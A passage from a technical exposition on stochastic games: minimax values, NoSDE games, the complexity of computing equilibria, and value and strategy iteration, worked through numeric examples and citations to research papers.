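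The minimax theorem applies to mixed strategies because the average payoff is linear in the probabilities with which each player picks a complete policy. But the theorem alone gives only a random choice of policies for one starting state. It doesn't guarantee that a single deterministic policy is enough, or that such a policy would work from other starting states.

Attia and Oliu-Barton bring the theorem back in a different way. They take a guess z for the value at one state and replace each ratio by its numerator minus z times its denominator. For state A this gives a table of ordinary numbers:

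| | Min pays | Min returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Max stops** | 1 − z | 1 − z |
| **Max goes** | 2.4 − z | 0.8 − 0.68z |

The correct z gives this one-round game a value of 0. At z = 20/17, the top row is −0.176 in both columns and the bottom row is 1.224 and 0, so the value is 0, attained at (go, return).

*Gradient dominance*, a weaker property than convexity, can also make the lower and upper values coincide. It means that a policy which no small change can improve is already a best response. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) shows that the two values coincide when the property holds for both players. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same two-sided property to prove that learners who adjust their policies step by step can reach equilibrium. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) describes an older minimax result without convexity,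 for von Neumann's ratio game, whose payoff is one expression divided by another. The minimax theorem for this game comes from Shapley's work on stochastic games.

### Two players who are not opponents

The Bellman operator needs only one number per state because Max's gain is Min's loss. If two actions at a state Min controls are equally good for Min, they are equally good for Max. When each player has a separate reward function, the player who controls a state may be indifferent between two actions that give the other player very different payoffs.

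Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, found a very small game in which this causes trouble. It has two states, no chance moves and a discount factor of 3/4:

| State | Owner | Action | Reward to Player 1 | Reward to Player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
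| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is stable:

- If Player 2 always keeps, Player 1 should send. This earns 0.75 × 12 = 9 from state 1, against 4 for always keeping.
- If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 should send too, which earns 36/7 ≈ 5.14 from state 2, against 4 for keeping.
- If Player 2 always sends, Player 1 should keep, because sending earns nothing.
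- If Player 1 always keeps, Player 2 should keep, and the loop begins again.

Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games, for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". They prove that each one has exactly one stationary equilibrium, which must be randomised. In this game, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Each player sees the state and the other's last move before choosing, so they are not randomising to hide their intentions, as players do in matching pennies.

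Each player's probability must make the other player indifferent between keeping and sending. Keeping forever is worth 4 to Player 1 at state 1, so sending must also be worth 4, which requires state 2 to be worth 16/3 to Player 1. At state 2, Player 1 gets 7 if Player 2 keeps and 3 if Player 2 sends, counting everything that follows. If Player 2 sends with probability q, the average is 7 − 4q, which equals 16/3 when q = 5/12. A similar calculation for Player 2 gives the 2/3.

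These totals are state-action values, or Q-values, which give the value of taking an action now and following the equilibrium afterwards. In an MDP or a zero-sum turn-based game, a player needs only the Q-values, because they can choose any action with the best one. In the NoSDE game, both actions have a Q-value of 4 for the player who is choosing, so the Q-values don't determine how often to choose each.

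The Q-values do not determine the equilibrium probabilities even indirectly. If Player 1's reward for "send" at state 1 rises from 0 to 1/4 and the reward for "keep" at state 2 rises from 3 to 13/4, Player 2 sends with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12 in equilibrium, and state 2 is worth 5 to Player 1 instead of 16/3. Yet every Q-value of both players stays the same. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has a counterpart with the same Q-values but a different stationary equilibrium, so no method that computes Q-values and derives a policy from them alone can find the stationary equilibrium in general.

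The missing information is a state's value to the player who does not own it. Zinkevich and colleagues suggested in a footnote that keeping state values as well as Q-values might avoid the problem. Hansen and Nie later proved that both players' state values are enough to recover an equilibrium by solving a system of linear inequalities. In the example, the equation 7 − 4q = 16/3 gives q = 5/12, and 7 − 4q = 5 gives q = 1/2.

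Value iteration, which works for zero-sum games, cycles in this game. If the values start at zero and each state's owner picks the action that looks best, the choices of Players 1 and 2 run through (keep, keep), (send, keep), (send, send), (keep, send) and back to (keep, keep). Zinkevich and colleagues used such cycles to define a different solution concept, the cyclic equilibrium, in which the players rotate through a fixed list of policies over time and neither gains by deviating. They then generated 1,000 random turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Up to 5% of the games had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, but value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of all the games. Learning algorithms can still reach the stationary equilibrium if they don't derive the policy from the Q-values. *Combining No-regret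 and Q-learning* (2019) tested several on this game, and two of them found the equilibrium probability of 2/3.

Memory never helps in a zero-sum game, but it can also matter in general-sum games, where *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) notes that the best results often require strategies that respond to past actions, such as tit-for-tat. In the NoSDE game, for example, the stationary equilibrium from state 1 is worth 4 to Player 1 and 16/3 to Player 2. Suppose instead that Player 1 sends, Player 2 keeps from then on, and both switch to the stationary equilibrium if Player 2 ever sends the game back. Player 2 then has no reason to send, since it would earn 0.75 × 16/3 = 4, the same as keeping. This arrangement is worth 9 to Player 1 and 6 to Player 2, so both are better off.

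### How hard stationary equilibria are to find

Every discounted general-sum game has a stationary equilibrium if randomised policies are allowed. Hansen and Nie credit the proofs to Fink and Takahashi. The question is whether anyone can compute such an equilibrium efficiently.

Finding a Nash equilibrium was already thought to be hard when players move simultaneously, because a game with one state is then an ordinary one-round game. Finding an equilibrium of a one-round game is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find, and PPAD-hardness is the standard evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. This argument does not carry over to turn-based games, because only one player makes choices in a turn-based game with one state, and that player picks the best reward.

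Two papers from April 2022 showed that turn-based games are hard all the same. Jin and colleagues proved it for games with many players, each owning one state, and for any discount factor from 1/2 up. Daskalakis and colleagues proved it for two players and a discount factor of 1/2. In both cases even an approximate equilibrium, with a fixed error that does not shrink as the game grows, is hard to find. Jin and colleagues compare the cases as follows, where "polynomial" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists:

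| Game | Fixed number of steps, policies may change over time | Discounted, stationary policies |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Turn-based | polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| Turn-based, with each player's rewards confined to one state of their own and all of one sign | polynomial | polynomial |

The polynomial results for a fixed number of steps come from backward induction, which works from the last step to the first. In the last row, a deterministic equilibrium always exists.

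The hardness proofs build logic circuits out of games. The probability that a player chooses action 1 in a given state represents the value on a wire, and small groups of states act as gates. In Hansen and Nie's version, a NOT gate has an input state u, owned by Player 2, and an output state v, owned by Player 1. At v, action 0 leads to u, where Player 1 receives 1 if Player 2 chooses action 1, while action 1 leads to a modest fixed reward. Player 1 therefore chooses 0 at v if Player 2 usually chooses 1 at u, and chooses 1 if Player 2 usually chooses 0, so the output is the opposite of the input. Any equilibrium of the whole game solves the circuit.

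The gate relies on general-sum rewards. Player 2's action at u gives Player 1 a reward without reducing Player 2's total, and Player 2's choice there depends on a different gate. In a zero-sum game, whatever Player 1 received at u would be subtracted from Player 2's total.

Equilibrium from a random start is a weaker requirement than perfect equilibrium, and the hardness results for it are also weaker. Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness when the permitted error is c/S, for a constant c and S states. This matches the factor of S between average and single-state errors described earlier. For a constant error, their proof relies on the unproved "PCP for PPAD" conjecture that solving circuits stays hard even when a solution may violate a small fraction of the gates.

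For two players, Hansen and Nie (2025) showed that the problem is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete, and that a game with rational data always has a rational stationary equilibrium. They also showed that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and payoffs scaled to the same range, finding an equilibrium to within any error below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, is hard even if the players strictly alternate and have at most two actions per state. The problem may still be easy for larger errors.

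Equilibria are harder to compute with more players. Hansen and Nie constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities. With four players, computing an equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) shows that in turn-based games with target states, it is NP-hard to find an approximate stationary equilibrium that meets given payoff requirements, even if an exact one exists.

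The saddle-point theory depends on there being two players as well as on the rewards summing to zero. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who never acts and receives minus the total of the other two players' rewards. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) finds that stationary equilibria remain intractable to compute even when rewards come from pairwise interactions on a network, unless the network is a star, where one player takes part in every interaction.

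In one-round games, a common way around the hardness is to let a shared device recommend actions. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the device, and linear programming finds one efficiently. This does not help with stationary policies in turn-based games. Only one player acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues used this to show that such equilibria are hard to find in simultaneous-move stochastic games, which include the turn-based ones. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem stays hard even where the two kinds of equilibrium can differ, in games where one player controls all the transitions and both affect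 the rewards.

Giving up stationarity, so that policies can depend on the time step, does help. If the players ignore everything after H steps, backward induction solves the resulting H-step game, and the error is at most γᴴ of the payoff range. With γ = 3/4, 17 steps bring the error below 1% of that range. The number of steps needed grows as γ approaches 1.

Better results are possible when players can use the whole history. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) studies two-player turn-based games with a fixed number of steps, in which a mediator recommends each action only when the player needs to take it. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes, to any desired accuracy, an equilibrium that maximizes a chosen weighted sum of the players' payoffs. Instead of a Q-value, the algorithm uses a curve for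 each state and action, which gives the best payoff one player can have for each payoff to the other. The curves can have too many corners to write down, so the algorithm evaluates them only at the points it needs.

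## Which methods for one-player decision problems still work with two players?

A player whose opponent has fixed a stationary policy faces an MDP. If Max's policy is fixed, we get Min's MDP by replacing the actions at each of Max's states with a single action. Its reward is the average of r(s, a) weighted by Max's probability of choosing each action a, and its next state follows the same weighted average of the distributions p(· | s, a). Only Min still has choices, so computing a best response to Max's policy means solving this MDP.

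In the running example, suppose Max tosses a fair coin at every visit to A. State A then has a reward of 1/2 and leads to B with probability 1/2, and otherwise play ends. Min chooses only at B, where paying costs 3 and returning costs 10/7 in total, so Min should return. If Max's policy has memory, the state of Min's MDP must also include that memory. For example, the policy "go on the first visit to A and stop on the second" requires two copies of A, one for each visit.

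An MDP is a game in which Min owns no states, so any method for games also solves MDPs. Of the three standard methods for MDPs, value iteration and policy iteration carry over to two players. The third is linear programming, and nobody knows a linear programme of reasonable size that solves these games.

### Value iteration

For games, value iteration is the repeated application of the Bellman operator T from the existence proof. The table below continues the earlier calculation, which started from zeros, to a fourth application and adds the errors:

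| Applications of T | A | B | Largest error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.471 | 1.471 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.471 | 1.176 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.176 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.4 | 0.071 | 0.753 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.448 | 0.056 | 0.602 |

The bound in the last column follows from the contraction property, because after k applications of T the largest error is at most γᵏ times its starting value. If the starting error is D, about ln(D/ε)/(1 − γ) applications are enough to guarantee an error below ε.

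The actual error falls faster here. From the second application on, every two applications multiply it by 0.32, compared with 0.64 in the bound, because half of the returns from B end the game. The bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 23 applications, but 7 are enough. *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) relates the speed of value iteration to the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrices, which accounts for the chance that the game ends. In the running example, that eigenvalue is √0.32 ≈ 0.57, including the discount.

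Since v\* is not known in advance, the computer needs a test for when to stop, and one follows from the existence proof. If an application of T changes no entry by more than d, all later changes add up to at most γd/(1 − γ), so the remaining error is at most that large. The fourth application in the table changed B by 0.048 and A not at all, so the error is at most 4 × 0.048 = 0.192.

### Playing well with approximate values

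The end goal is a good policy. Suppose every entry of a table u is within ε of v\*, and let π be the policy that picks the best action according to u in each of Max's states. How much can Max lose by following π against the most damaging opponent?

Let w(s) be what π secures from state s. Write T_π for the operator that uses π's action at Max's states and takes the minimum at Min's states. It is monotone and contracts by γ, just as T does, and w is its fixed point, because w solves the MDP that Min faces. Since π picks the best-looking actions under u, we also have T_π u = Tu. Therefore

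v\* − w = (Tv\* − Tu) + (T_π u − T_π w).

Let L be the largest loss v\*(s) − w(s) in any state. No entry of Tv\* − Tu exceeds γε. The tables u and w are at most ε + L apart, so no entry of T_π u − T_π w exceeds γ(ε + L). This gives L ≤ γε + γ(ε + L), and so

L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

The same bound holds for Min, so if both players derive their policies from u, the pair's exploitability is at most 4γε/(1 − γ). The factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 8 for γ = 0.8 and 198 for γ = 0.99.

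The bound is a worst case, and often the loss is exactly zero. After one application of T, the table in the running example is (1, 1), from which Max would wrongly choose "stop" and lose 3/17. From the second application on, the players would choose "go" and "return", which are optimal, even though the values in the table are still wrong. An error of ε in the table changes each action's score by at most γε, so an action whose true score is more than 2γε below the best cannot be chosen. The smallest such gap in the running example is 3/17, the loss from stopping, so any table within 0.11 of v\* leads to optimal play.

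If all the data are rational, the margins cannot be arbitrarily small. Chatterjee and colleagues consider games written as n equations, each a minimum, a maximum or a weighted average. If the numbers in each average have a common denominator of at most D, a table within 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹Dⁿ) of the true values is enough to identify optimal choices. Solving the linear equations for those choices then gives the exact values. Value iteration needs a number of steps proportional to n·log D/(1 − γ) to get that close, so it takes more steps when the data have more digits.

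### Strategy iteration

A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this dependence on digits. The number of arithmetic operations it performs is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, whatever the rewards and probabilities are. Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for turn-based games with a fixed discount factor.

It extends policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced for MDPs in 1960. Akian, Cochet-Terrasson and colleagues (2018), in *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff*, trace the two-player version to Hoffman and Karp in 1966, for a class of games scored by long-run averages, and independently to Denardo in 1967, for discounted games. Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair described it again in 1973. One player improves while the other always responds fully:

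1. Compute Min's best response to Max's current policy, and the resulting value w(s) of every state.
2. At each of Max's states, score every action by r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′). If some action scores higher than the current one, switch to the best. Otherwise keep the current action.
3. Stop if no action changed. If any did, go back to step 1.

In the running example, Max starts with "stop". Min's best response is "return", which gives 1.4 at B compared with 3 for "pay", so w = (1, 1.4). At A, going gives 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 and stopping gives 1, so Max switches to "go". Min's best response is still "return", and the values become (20/17, 25/17). Stopping now gives less than going, so the algorithm ends with the exact values after one switch.

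Value iteration on the same table (1, 1.4) would raise A only to 1.12, because it computes the value to Max of going once and then receiving the old values, whereas strategy iteration computes the value of going at every visit.

Max's values never fall during this process. Let π be the current policy with values w, and let π′ be the next policy with values w′. The best-scoring actions score at least as much as the current ones, so T_π′ w = Tw ≥ T_π w = w. Because T_π′ is monotone, we can apply it again to both sides of T_π′ w ≥ w, and as often as we like:

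w ≤ T_π′ w ≤ T_π′(T_π′ w) ≤ …

The chain converges to the fixed point of T_π′, which is w′. So w′ ≥ Tw ≥ w in every state.

If Max switches any action, some entry of Tw is larger than the same entry of w, so the value of at least one state strictly rises. The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier policy, and it stops because there are finitely many policies. When it stops, w = Tw, so w = v\*, the only table with that property. Max keeps the current action when scores are tied, because otherwise the algorithm might swap equally good actions forever.

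The proof also covers versions that switch only some of the improving actions. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (Qiao and Yao, 2026) uses this argument for a single switch to show that the value of the switched state rises by at least the action's advantage, the amount by which its score exceeds the current value. In the running example, the advantage of "go" was 0.12, and the value of A rose by 3/17 ≈ 0.176. More generally, *The Complexity of All-Switches Strategy Improvement* (2018) notes that switching any subset of the improving actions gives a strictly better policy.

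Min can also be the player who improves, with Max responding. If Min starts with "pay", Max's best response is "go", which gives the values (2.4, 3). Returning would then give 1 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 1.96 instead of 3, so Min switches, and the values fall to (20/17, 25/17).

### How many rounds strategy iteration needs

The inequality w′ ≥ Tw means that each round of strategy iteration does at least as well as one application of T. So after k rounds, the largest gap between v\* and Max's values is at most γᵏ times its initial size. This guarantees only an approximate answer, but it also leads to a bound on the number of rounds needed to reach the exact solution.

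An action's loss is how much worse its owner does by taking it instead of an optimal action, when both players play optimally afterwards. For example, the loss of "stop" is 3/17. Let d be the largest loss among the actions in Max's current policy. Max gives up at most d at each step, and Min's replies can only add to Max's total, so the gap is at most d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ). Any later policy that still uses the action with loss d has a gap of at least d at that action's state.

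Together, these two facts rule out the action after enough rounds. After k more rounds the gap is at most γᵏd/(1 − γ), and once this bound drops below d, Max's policy can never contain the action again. This happens when k exceeds ln(1/(1 − γ))/ln(1/γ), which is about 7.2 for γ = 0.8. Each such stretch of rounds permanently removes at least one action, and Max has only finitely many.

With m actions in total, this gives a bound of order (m/(1 − γ)) · log(1/(1 − γ)) rounds, which Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2026. Hansen and colleagues had proved the earlier bound,

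O( (m/(1 − γ)) · log(n/(1 − γ)) ),

for a game with n states. They added up the gaps over all states where the argument above uses the largest gap, and this is where the extra n comes from. The saving is modest but real: with 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, the older analysis guarantees the loss of an action every 1,833 rounds, and the newer one every 459.

Hansen and colleagues gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for these games at a fixed discount factor. They built on Yinyu Ye's proof that Howard's policy iteration solves an MDP in O((mn/(1 − γ)) · log(n/(1 − γ))) rounds. Ye's proof relied on the linear programme for MDPs, which two-player games lack. Hansen and colleagues replaced the quantities from linear programming with quantities defined in the game, and their proof also removed a factor of n from Ye's bound.

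Each round includes computing a best response, which takes as much computation as solving an MDP, but usually few rounds are needed. Akian and colleagues used a version for long-run average rewards to solve structured games with a million states and ten million actions in a few hours on a single processor core.

### When the discount factor is close to 1

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is a constant only if γ is fixed. Storing γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about 50 bits, but 1/(1 − γ) is then about 10¹⁵. If γ is part of the input, the bounds above are therefore exponential in the size of the input.

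Friedmann's *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms* (2011) constructs families of games on which strategy iteration takes exponentially many rounds, so the problem is not just a weakness of the analysis. The result covers the version above, where every state switches to its best-scoring action, and a version that computes the best possible combination of switches in each round. According to Akian and colleagues, Friedmann's original example was a parity game, a type of chance-free game from program verification, and others extended it to MDPs and stochastic games.

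Examples of this kind often work like a binary counter. Max's actions at certain states represent the digits of a number, and the rewards make the algorithm move from the policy that encodes one number to the policy that encodes the next. With 30 digits, the algorithm takes about a billion rounds.

Games without chance looked like a possible exception, because a single player's chance-free problems are easier. In those problems, the running time depends heavily on the rule for switching actions. Dantzig's rule changes the action in only one state per round, the one with the largest advantage. Post and Ye proved in 2015 that this rule solves MDPs without chance in strongly polynomial time, whatever γ is. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, showed that Howard's rule, which switches every state at once, can take exponentially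 many rounds on the same problems, even with two actions per state.

Three papers from 2026 asked whether Dantzig's rule remains fast with two players. The table gives the worst case without chance and with no limit on γ:

| Game | All states switch at once | One switch per round (Dantzig's rule) |
|---|---|---|
| One player | exponential | strongly polynomial |
| Two players, no loop involving both | exponential | strongly polynomial |
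| Two players, any loops | exponential | exponential |

*The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial* (Mei, Sun and Ye, 2026) gives the positive result in the middle row. The class of games it covers includes those that always move forward from stage to stage, such as chess with a record of the moves made, and still allows a single player to loop within a stage. The negative result in the last row appeared in October in *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (Mei, 2026), which gives a family of games with 4h + 2 states on which the rule needs exactly 2ʰ − 1 rounds, or 1,048,575 rounds for 82 states. Even if the only allowed costs are −1, 0 and 1, the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial.

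With one player, switching into a profitable loop gains much more than the advantage that prompted the switch, because play goes around the loop repeatedly. The algorithm therefore makes great progress. In Mei's games, each switch also opens a profitable loop, but the loop passes through a state the opponent controls. The opponent's next best response leaves the loop, and the extra gain disappears.

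Qiao and Yao isolated this effect by comparing two versions of a game with k levels. Dantzig's rule needs k switches if Min can only move forward, but 2ᵏ⁺¹ − k − 2 if Min can also send play back. For k = 20, that is 20 switches versus 2,097,130.

Judging each switch by its actual gain after Min responds does not fix the problem. Qiao and Yao proved that, on one family of games, any run that uses either this rule or Dantzig's rule at each step makes exponentially many switches. However, a different method that works backwards through the parts of the game solves their examples for Dantzig's rule in time proportional to the number of states and actions. The long runs are therefore due to the algorithm and do not show that the games themselves are hard.

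The examples that make strategy iteration slow also seem to depend on exact reward values. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) shows that variants of strategy iteration take polynomial time on average when a little random noise is added to the rewards of a chance-free game after an adversary has chosen them. Loff and Skomra proved a similar result in 2024 for games in which every state has the same long-run value. An earlier lower bound on randomly perturbed MDPs rules out the same guarantee for games with chance.

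Other algorithms have better worst-case guarantees for general games. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) shows how to find fixed points of operators such as T in slightly more than polynomial time. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) covers games that are scored by long-run averages and have a fixed number of chance positions.

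### Letting both players switch at once

In each round of strategy iteration, Max only improves its policy, while Min solves a whole MDP. A variant avoids solving the MDP by evaluating a pair of policies and then letting both players switch to their best-scoring actions at the same time. This variant can fail in general, but in the running example it reaches (go, return) from any pair in one round.

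In general it does not. Chatterjee and colleagues and Dell'Erba, Dumas and Schewe (2024), in *An Objective Improvement Approach to Solving Discounted Payoff Games*, both cite Anne Condon's work from the early 1990s for this. A game with three states and γ = 0.8 is enough to see the problem:

| State | Owner | Action | Reward to Max | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Min | to Y | 0 | the game moves to Y |
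| X | Min | to Z | 0 | the game moves to Z |
| Y | Max | leave | 2 | play ends |
| Y | Max | back | 1.8 | the game moves to X |
| Z | Max | leave | 3 | play ends |
| Z | Max | back | 0 | the game moves to X |

If Max leaves from both states and Min moves to Z, simultaneous switching produces the following sequence:

| Round | Choice at X | Choice at Y | Choice at Z | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
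|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to Z | leave | leave | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | to Y | back | leave | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | to Z | back | back | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | to Z | leave | leave | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |

In round 1, Y is worth only 2, so Min switches to moving there. Max also switches in that round, because going back to X from Y is worth 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3.72. Each switch would have made sense if the other player had not switched, but together they create a loop between X and Y that gives Max a reward of 1.8 each time around.

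The loop raises the value of X to 4, so Max now goes back from Z too, for 3.2 instead of 3. At the same time, Min switches to Z to avoid the loop. Play then moves between X and Z forever, and Max earns nothing. With X worth 0, Max leaves from both states, and the players are back at their original strategies.

At the saddle point, Min moves to Z, and Max goes back from Y and leaves from Z. This gives X, Y and Z values of 2.4, 3.72 and 3. Strategy iteration finds this saddle point from the same starting policy for Max, which is to leave everywhere. Min's best response to that policy is to move to Y. Max then switches to "back" at Y, Min responds by moving to Z, and no improving action remains.

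The proof that values rise breaks down because, in round 1, the best score is above the current value at Y but below it at X. Tw is therefore neither above nor below w, so the proof cannot use monotonicity. Value iteration also updates both players at once, but it moves the values only one step at a time, and they converge because T is a contraction.

### Why the linear programme fails

When Max owns every state, v\* is the smallest table that satisfies

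v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

Any table v with this property satisfies v ≥ Tv, so applying T repeatedly can only lower it, and the limit is v\*. A computer can therefore find v\* in polynomial time by solving the linear programme that minimises the sum of all entries subject to these inequalities. When Min owns every state, the inequalities are reversed and v\* is the largest table that satisfies them.

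With two players, the inequalities point one way at Max's states and the other way at Min's. In the running example they are

v(A) ≥ 1, v(A) ≥ 0.8 · v(B), v(B) ≤ 3, v(B) ≤ 1 + 0.4 · v(A).

The true values satisfy all four inequalities, but they are neither the smallest nor the largest solution. The sum v(A) + v(B) has no minimum, because v(B) can fall without limit, and no maximum, because v(A) can rise without limit. The region has three corners, (1, 1.25), (20/17, 25/17) and (5, 3), and (20/17, 25/17) is the only point where each state has an inequality that holds as an equality.

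Some linear objective always singles out v\*, because v\* is always a corner of the region. Here, minimising v(A) − v(B) works. But the right weights depend on the optimal policies, which are what we want to find. In the three-state game above, minimising the sum of the values of Max's states minus the value of X gives the correct answer of 2.4 for X. If we add a copy of Y that no action leads to, the true values of the original states don't change, but the same rule now gives 0.25 for X.

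Dell'Erba and colleagues give an algorithm that addresses this difficulty for games without chance. It keeps all the inequalities but changes the objective. For a chosen pair of policies, it minimizes the sum of the differences between the two sides of the inequalities for the chosen actions. No difference can be negative, and the minimum is zero exactly when the pair is optimal. If the minimum is positive, the algorithm adjusts the pair and minimizes again.

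The idea also works on the running example. For (stop, pay) the objective is (v(A) − 1) + (3 − v(B)), and its minimum is 29/17, at the corner (20/17, 25/17). The inequalities for "go" and "return" hold with equality there, and with that pair the minimum is 0. Both players' actions enter the calculation in the same way, and there is no risk of cycling, as there is with simultaneous switching.

### The complementarity problem

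To state the whole problem at once, we need a condition that linear inequalities cannot express: in every state, at least one action must be exactly as good as the state's value. Write the difference between the two sides of each inequality as

a₁ = v(A) − 1 for "stop", a₂ = v(A) − 0.8 · v(B) for "go",

b₁ = 3 − v(B) for "pay", b₂ = 1 + 0.4 · v(A) − v(B) for "return".

The table v is the value of the game exactly when none of the four numbers is negative, a₁ · a₂ = 0 and b₁ · b₂ = 0. We can eliminate v(A) and v(B), which leaves

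a₂ = a₁ + 0.8 · b₁ − 1.4

b₂ = 0.4 · a₁ + b₁ − 1.6.

A linear complementarity problem is the problem of finding non-negative numbers that satisfy linear equations like these, with at least one zero in each pair. Jurdziński and Savani put discounted games into this form in 2008. In this example, the solution is a₁ = 3/17, b₁ = 26/17 and a₂ = b₂ = 0. The non-zero numbers are the losses from stopping and from paying.

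The coefficients of a₁ and b₁ form a matrix with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.4, 1). Its diagonal entries and its determinant, 0.68, are all positive. These are its principal minors, and a matrix whose principal minors are all positive is called a P-matrix. A complementarity problem with a P-matrix has exactly one solution whatever the constants are, which matches the fact that every discounted game has exactly one value. If Max also owned B, the coefficients 0.8 and 0.4 would become negative, and the problem would reduce to a linear programme.

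The same conditions give a quadratic programme, which minimises a₁ · a₂ + b₁ · b₂ over the region the inequalities define. In the running example this sum is 0.2625 at the corner (1, 1.25), 10.4 at (5, 3) and 0 at the true values. *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2020) treats quadratic programming as the third class of algorithms, alongside value iteration and strategy iteration.

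For any number of actions per state, Mei and colleagues write the conditions in terms of a count for each action. The count is the expected discounted number of times play uses the action when the game starts once from every state. Under (go, return), the counts are 35/17 for "go", 45/17 for "return", and zero for "stop" and "pay". A pair of policies is optimal when every action's difference has the correct sign for its owner and every action with a positive count has a difference of zero. These are the usual optimality conditions of the linear programme for an MDP, but not for a two-player game, because the signs for Min's actions are reversed.

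Mei reports that Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen applied interior-point methods, which are standard algorithms for linear programming, to the P-matrix form of these games. Their running-time bounds still depend on the discount factor.

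## What changes when both players move at the same time?

In Shapley's general model, both players choose an action in every state, and neither sees the other's choice until both have made it. Rewards and transitions then depend on both actions. If Max takes action a and Min takes action b in state s, Min pays Max r(s, a, b), and the game moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, b). Given a table v of values for the states that may come next, the players in state s face a matrix game. This is a one-round game with a row for each of Max's actions, a column for each of Min's, and the entry

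r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′)

in row a and column b. The Shapley operator from the existence proof updates v(s) to the value of this matrix game, and its fixed point is the table of the game's values.

*The Complexity of Ergodic Mean-payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2014) defines turn-based games as those in which at most one player has more than one action in each state. In the running example, with the true values filled in, the matrix for state A is therefore a single column with entries 1 and 20/17, and the matrix for state B is a single row with entries 3 and 25/17. Having both players choose at the same time would change nothing in these states, because the player with only one action has nothing to reveal.

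### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player secretly lays down a coin. Max wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not:

| | Min: heads | Min: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Max: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Max: tails** | −1 | 1 |

Suppose Max plays heads with probability p. Max's average payoff is 2p − 1 if Min plays heads and 1 − 2p if Min plays tails, and the smaller of the two is highest at p = 1/2, where both are 0. Min can also hold Max to 0 by playing heads with probability 1/2, so the value is 0.

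If Max must move first and Min sees the coin, Min always picks the other side and Max gets −1. Tossing the coin doesn't help Max, because Min sees how it landed. If Min must move first, Max gets +1. If both move at the same time, the value is 0, so the value of the same payoff table depends on what each player sees before moving.

Max can announce "I will toss a fair coin" without losing anything, because the mixture guarantees an expected payoff of 0 even against an opponent who knows it. Only the outcome of the toss must stay secret. In a game tree, an information set can hide a move by grouping positions that a player cannot tell apart, but a turn-based stochastic game has no way to hide a move.

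For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) in which no pair of pure choices is a saddle point, the value is

(ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

The value of any matrix game equals the determinant of some square part of the matrix divided by the sum of that part's cofactors, a formula that Attia and Oliu-Barton credit to Shapley and Snow. In matching pennies, that part is the whole two-by-two matrix, and the value is 0/4 = 0.

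### Bounds from taking turns

Making Max move first in every round and showing the move to Min turns any simultaneous-move game into a turn-based one. The new game needs an extra state for each pair of a state and a Max action, so a game with 10 states and 5 Max actions in each grows to 60 states. Each round now takes two steps, so the discount factor per step must be √γ, and the rewards must be divided by √γ because they arrive one step later.

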